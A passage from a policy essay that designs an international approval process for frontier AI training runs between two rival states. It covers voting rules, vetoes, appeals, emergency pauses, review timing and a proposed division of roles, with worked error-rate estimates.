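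Early international organisations required unanimity because states thought that being outvoted would violate their sovereignty, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures*. Technical unions of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries began to use majority voting because unanimity was impractical, their powers were narrow, and their experts accepted being outvoted more readily than diplomats did. A gate could let technical staff settle test procedures by majority but keep the decision to allow a run subject to a veto.

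If each rival has a veto, B might refuse a run it believed to be safe in order to slow A down. Sah and Stiglitz leave out this possibility because they assume that committee members want the same thing and differ only in judgment. If B refused 30% of safe applications for this reason, the share that passed under unanimity would fall from 72.9% to 51%. Under a majority rule, with B as one of the three reviewers, 92% would still pass, but A and one friendly reviewer could outvote B.

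B already has a kind of veto, because it can stop observing the cap and let its own developers train larger models. A formal veto at least makes B object before A's run starts. The rules could also require B to say which claim in the safety case it rejects and what evidence would change its mind. B could still invent a reason, but the international staff could check it, and a series of weak reasons would embarrass B in front of other states.

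A refusal should leave the developer with its existing cap and 10^25 model. If the reviewers refuse because the 10^25 model is itself dangerous, they would also need the power to restrict its use and warn developers with similar models, much as in Alaga and Schuett's pausing scheme.

### Appeals and emergency pauses

A developer that is refused needs a way to appeal, or a single biased reviewer could end its work. The web version of the draft treaty allows appeals only against excessive delay. Appeals against refusal are riskier, because if the panel hearing them could approve runs, it would become the real certifier, and developers would focus on persuading it. It would be safer for the panel to decide only whether the reviewers followed the agreed procedure and, if they did not, to send the application to different reviewers. The run would stay on hold throughout.

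No neutral body has the final say in disputes between the states. *Article XI* of If Anyone Builds It lets the Council take a serious case to the UN General Assembly and Security Council, as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. The United States and China can each veto a Security Council resolution, so if they are A and B, either can block one and leave the two governments to settle the dispute themselves.

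Some decisions are too urgent for either procedure. Scher and colleagues would let the head of their technical body change the compute limits immediately if inaction would pose a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The technical body could also pause a run that shows worrying abilities, but if the Council members' veto is read literally, the United States could block a pause in an American run.

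At a gate, stopping a run should be easier than starting one. If all three reviewers must agree before a run can continue, any one of them can stop it. But if each reviewer independently objects to a safe model 10% of the time, a safe run would have a 27% chance of being stopped at each checkpoint, and a 61% chance of being stopped at least once over three checkpoints. One reviewer could therefore be allowed to pause a run for three days, with a second reviewer's support needed to extend the pause. Two or more reviewers would object to a safe model only 2.8% of the time. A short pause does the developer little harm, since it can resume from the saved checkpoint.

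### Thirty days or ninety

Three 30-day reviews take 90 days in sequence and 30 days in parallel. Reviewing in sequence saves work because once one reviewer refuses an application, the later ones don't have to review it. With the same error rates as before, an unsafe application would need 1.1 reviews on average and a safe one 2.7, while in parallel every application needs three. If nine in ten applications are safe, the average in sequence is about 2.55 reviews, which saves only 15% of the work and makes developers of approved runs wait 60 days longer.

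Sah and Stiglitz likewise find that a committee whose members all review at once causes the least delay and a hierarchy the most. Parallel review helps keep opinions independent, because no reviewer can rely on an earlier signature. Its main drawback at a gate is that it takes more of the few available experts' time, including on applications the first reviewer would have refused.

If algorithms improve threefold a year, the same compute would be worth about 9% more after 30 days and 31% more after 90. Both gains are small beside a tenfold compute step, so a safe developer loses little in absolute terms by waiting, but it can fall well behind a competitor that already has its approval. Norman warns that when safety rules interfere with work, the most dedicated workers will find ways around them. A 90-day wait would give a developer's engineers more reason to look for gains that don't count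 toward the cap.

### One full division of the jobs

The illustrative arrangement below applies these rules to the application for a 10^26 run. No government or group has proposed it in this form.

| Stage | Who acts | What they are answerable for | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety case | The developer, with a senior executive's signature | A complete and accurate file, including failed tests | Before day 1 |
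| Testing | Private evaluators chosen by lot, and A's institute for classified subjects | Drawing out what the 10^25 model can do | Days 1 to 28 |
| Checks on testing | International staff from neither A nor B, who also run B's sealed questions | The identity of the model and a rerun of a random sample | Days 1 to 28 |
| Review | The evaluators, A's institute and the international staff, in separate opinions | One named part of the case each, and a second check on another | Days 29 to 38 |
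| Sign-off | The governments of A and B | The decision, with written reasons for a refusal | By day 45 |
| Pauses | Any one reviewer for three days, any two for longer | A stated reason | During the run |

A single unfavourable opinion at the review stage ends the application. If all three are favourable, both governments must sign, and silence counts as refusal. The 28 days of testing give evaluators the 20 working days they say they often need. With the error rates above, and with B refusing 30% of safe applications for its own reasons, about half of safe runs would pass at the first attempt.

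Developers would first object that half of the careful applicants would fail through no fault of their own, and the objection is partly fair. They would probably ask for silence to count as approval, for permission to start the run while reviewers finished, and for outsiders to advise their management instead of deciding. Starting early would defeat the purpose of the review, because a twelve-day run would end before the reviewers had written anything. Developers would have a stronger complaint about secrets, because three outside organisations would have some access to the model or the records about it.

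Supporters of accredited evaluators object to government sign-off because a government could refuse a run for political reasons even after every independent reviewer had approved it. They would prefer a certificate with legal force of its own, and perhaps a second evaluator in place of A's institute. But B would have no reason to accept a certificate that A's law created.

Those who favour national institutes with an international check would accept A's institute as a reviewer but reject nearly everything that involves B, including the international rerun and B's signature. This would protect A's secrets much better, but B could object only through a slow complaint about A's regulators.

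Advocates of an international body would ask why only two governments sign when a dangerous model could harm everyone. Requiring unanimous reviews makes it harder for A and B to trade approvals, since an unfavourable opinion from the international staff would stop a run that both governments wanted. But A and B would also be best placed to rewrite the rules, and they could drop the requirement for the staff's opinion the first time it blocked such a run.
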